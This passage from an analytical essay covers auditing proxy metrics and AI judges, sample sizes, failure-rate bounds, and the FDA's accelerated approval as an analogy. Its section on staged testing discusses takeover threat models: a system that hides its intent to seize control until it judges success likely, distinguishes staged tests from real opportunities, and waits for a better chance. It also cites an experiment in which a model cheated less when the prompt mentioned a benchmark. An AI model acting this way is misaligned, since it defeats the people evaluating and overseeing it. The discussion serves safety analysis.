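An audit can also fail because the new policy is better. Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good outputs and 10 per cent of bad ones, whichever policy wrote them. If half of the old policy's outputs are good, then 90 per cent of those that pass are good, and so are 10 per cent of those that fail. Now suppose 80 per cent of the new policy's outputs are good. The judge passes 74 per cent of them, and the curve fitted to the old policy predicts that 69 per cent are good. The average residual (actual minus predicted) is +0.11, although the judge is just as accurate as before. Landesberg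 and Narayan saw this effect when they fitted the curve to data with 30 per cent positive labels and applied it to data with about 51 per cent, which made the estimates 0.14 too low. A developer should therefore check the sign of the residual. If it is positive, the proxy underestimates the new system, which is usually safer than overestimating it.

### How many labels an audit needs

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average bias δ in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a developer needs about

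n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / δ)²

labels, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. For σ = 0.3, this gives:

| Average bias to detect | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 283 |
| 0.02 | 1,766 |
| 0.01 | 7,064 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. With this σ, 50 labels would be enough to reliably detect a bias of about 0.12, and 200 would be enough for about 0.06. This is enough to catch a badly misjudged system but not to settle a close comparison between two good ones. The formula also leaves out error in the fitted curve, so somewhat more labels are needed than it implies.

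If a rule passes every system that shows no statistically significant bias, a biased system is more likely to pass when the audit is small. With 20 labels, a system whose quality the judge overrates by 0.05 would pass 88 per cent of the time. It is safer to set a tolerance in advance and pass a system only if the whole 95 per cent interval for harmful bias lies within it. With a tolerance of 0.05 and an unbiased judge, the chance of passing is 80 per cent with 283 labels and about 11 per cent with 20.

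Repeated attempts weaken the audit too. Suppose a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, and the judge overrates each of them by 0.05. With 283 labels, each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of showing no significant bias, so the chance that at least one of five passes is 67 per cent. The developer should count the failed attempts and audit the passing candidate again on fresh labels. It should also keep the audit labels out of training, or the policy will optimise against the audit as well.

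Averages reveal very little about rare disasters. If one output in 1,000 is bad enough to lose a full point of quality, the average falls by only 0.001. Detecting that drop through the average residual would take about 700,000 labels. Counting failures takes far fewer labels, because 3,000 random outputs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

If n random outputs contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The exact limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 283 outputs, the limit is about 1.1 per cent, or more than 10,000 failures in a million uses.

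Developers can set a tighter limit on the rate of serious failures if they know which kinds of question can cause them. Suppose that serious failures can occur only in questions about drug doses, which make up 1 per cent of use. If 3,000 such questions produce no failures, the overall failure rate is below about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the limit from 3,000 ordinary questions. This calculation holds only if developers have found all the dangerous kinds of question, graders recognise failures, and the system behaves the same way in the audit as in use.

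### Acting on the proxy hides the outcomes

An audit before release covers the system and its users as they were at the time. Schultzberg points out that once a company acts on a proxy, it stops collecting the data needed to notice a change. Before the support-agent company adopted his shipping rule, it learned the true effect of every change it tested. Afterwards it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling effects on the score, so it doesn't measure the outcomes of the releases whose risk the rule is meant to limit.

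The company may not notice that anything is missing, because under the normal model it can still estimate every parameter from the middling changes, and the formula still gives a reassuring answer. But Schultzberg proves that everything the company observes is compatible with any rate of harm among the released changes, from 0 to 100 per cent.

His remedy is to run outcome tests on a random fraction of the changes that the company would otherwise release on the score alone. The selection has to be random because staff who choose what to audit may avoid the doubtful cases or audit only those. In the support-agent example, released changes should improve the true outcome by 0.38 points on average. If the audited changes fall clearly short of that, the company goes back to running outcome tests on every change.

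To see how well this works, Schultzberg simulated a company with 150 candidate changes per period. From the seventh period, each point of true score gain above 2 points lowered the expected outcome by 0.08 points.

| | No audits | 40% of releases audited |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that detected the break | 1.7% | 96% |
| Releases with no benefit or harm, after the break, per run | 59 | 23 |

Without audits, 31 per cent of releases brought no benefit or did harm, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10 per cent. The company in that column still monitored its ordinary A/B tests, but only a few of the affected changes went through those tests, too few to trigger an alarm.

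Audits detected the break after a median of 3.5 periods. With about 19 releases per period and 40 per cent of them audited, that meant auditing fewer than 30 changes, which is a modest effort. But by then the company had released about 20 changes that did no good. Random audits limit how long a bad proxy stays in use, so they suit mistakes that a company can make a few times without serious harm. The 40 per cent rate is also only one setting in one simulation, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question.

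### Provisional trust in medicine

Since 1992, the FDA has provisionally trusted surrogates through its accelerated approval programme. It first approves a treatment based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, then either converts this to regular approval or withdraws it after a confirmatory trial. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals up to 30 June 2025.

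Many confirmations take years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) followed 161 American cancer drug approvals based on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, the FDA had converted 44 per cent to regular approval, 14 per cent had been withdrawn and 42 per cent were still pending. The pending share overstates the delay because it includes recent approvals. Another study covered 46 cancer drug approvals that were at least five years old. Of these, 22 per cent were off the market and 15 per cent still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years (AACR, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024). Only 43 per cent had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life within five years (The ASCO Post, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years*).

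Waiting would also have shortened some patients' lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access to 90 cancer treatments gave patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of that gain. Of the roughly 179,000 patients who received the treatments early, 45 per cent took one that extends survival and 17 per cent took one that later lost its approval. A regulator that granted only the three best approvals early would have secured most of the benefit with much less risk, but the surrogate results did not identify them.

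The confirmation is often weak. Naci and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in the confirmatory trial, and that only 20 per cent of the cancer treatments the FDA considered verified between 1992 and 2017 had improved overall survival. A developer who audits one language-model judge with another runs the same risk, because the second judge is also a proxy.

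Withdrawal is slow and depends heavily on the companies. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) reports that manufacturers requested 92 per cent of withdrawals. The Institute for Progress notes that cancer drugs typically stay on sale even after follow-up studies fail to show longer survival. It also describes the FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which relied on a surrogate already in doubt. The drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, but several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the maker later took the drug off the market.

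There are signs of improvement. The time taken to withdraw cancer drugs without a clinical benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017, according to AACR. Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that conversion to full approval takes three years on average if the trial is running when the FDA grants accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it starts later. The FDA can now require companies to have the trial under way before approval, as RAPS's *Accelerated approval* explains. Delay is also a bad sign, because the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 converted cancer approvals.

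Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish safety studies quickly. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, outside the accelerated approval process but on condition that the manufacturer run a further safety study. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that the study had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients by the autumn of 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

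An AI developer that wants to rely on a proxy provisionally should therefore start the outcome study before release and set a date when permission expires unless the results are in. It can withdraw a model much faster than a regulator can withdraw a drug, but it also has less time to gather evidence. METR's time horizons would double about ten times during a three-year confirmatory study, and the results would describe a system that few people still used.

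### Is staged testing enough?

Provisional approval works only if someone can still withdraw the product after it fails. Supporters of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing gradually stronger systems, expect that people will still be able to withdraw AI systems that fail. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues that progress is continuous, so developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Real users find faults that laboratory tests miss, and it is better to find them while systems are too weak to do much damage.

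Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) and his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that this process breaks down at the first system that could overpower humanity. Developers can test their methods only on systems that could not, but the methods must work on the first one that could, because a failure might leave nobody to correct it. The move to such a dangerous system is itself a change in conditions, so methods that worked earlier may stop working.

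Joe Carlsmith accepts part of this in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He agrees that if AI systems could ever take control by trying, safety would depend on their not trying. But he thinks developers would have relevant evidence before that point, and that they don't have to reach it at all, because they can influence how much power AI systems have and how soon they get it.

Paul Christiano gives perhaps the best defense of staged testing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get the first critical case right but argues that they can learn a lot beforehand. Researchers can produce failures such as deception in weaker systems, study them repeatedly and find out which remedies work. Aircraft designers similarly learn a great deal about crashes without putting passengers at risk.

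The critics can answer that the most dangerous failure may leave no trace in earlier data. Suppose a system would seize control only if it judged its chance of success above 90 per cent, and no test or deployment has ever given it more than a 1 per cent chance. It would behave like a trustworthy system in every case so far, no matter how many there were. This resembles Schultzberg's result that outcomes from middling changes do not bound the harm from released ones.

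Supporters of staged testing can reply that real systems are unlikely to judge their chances so well. A series of gradually stronger systems with such a tendency would probably include one that tried too early and failed, and evaluators can stage convincing opportunities. This reply is weaker if systems can tell a staged opportunity from a real one. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2, unlike its predecessor, cheated far less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. If developers respond to each early attempt by training it away, they may also end up with a system that waits for a better chance.

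The record is also short. A chatbot may have billions of safe conversations, but for a failure that depends on capability, each generation of systems counts as roughly one observation. Ten generations without a catastrophe would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk as high as 26 per cent in the next one. That figure holds only if the next generation is a random draw from the same population, which is the assumption in dispute.

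Staged testing is well justified when failures are fairly common, visible and reversible, as most reward proxy failures are. When a failure would be irreversible, a clean test record is not enough. The developer also needs a separate reason to expect safety that would hold even if the proxy were wrong, such as limits on what the system can access or do. The developer needs to test those limits separately, since a stronger system may be better at getting around them.

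### Matching the evidence to the use

A proxy can be good enough for one purpose and unacceptable for another. Choosing the wrong model for further study wastes some money, while an unsupervised agent that controls medical equipment can kill someone before anyone completes an audit. The permissions below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Permitted use | Evidence needed first | Reason to stop |
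|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems for further study | A judge calibrated on gold labels, and a gap between systems larger than any plausible difference in the judge's bias | An audit finds a difference in bias as large as the gap |
| Reporting how good a system is | An audit of that system, with the 95% interval for its average residual inside a tolerance set in advance | A change of model, judge, prompt or type of user |
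| Training within a divergence limit | Gold scores from a trial run with the same starting policy and optimiser, continued past the limit, and fresh labels on the final policy | The gold score stops rising, or the policy reaches the limit |
| Releasing routine changes on the score alone | Proxy and outcome effects from many past changes of the same class, plus random audits of releases | Audited outcomes fall clearly below the prediction |
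| Unsupervised high-stakes use | True outcomes for this system in this use, at least 3/p failure-free cases for a tolerable failure rate p, and tested safeguards that keep failures reversible if the proxy is wrong | Any serious failure, or the loss of a safeguard |
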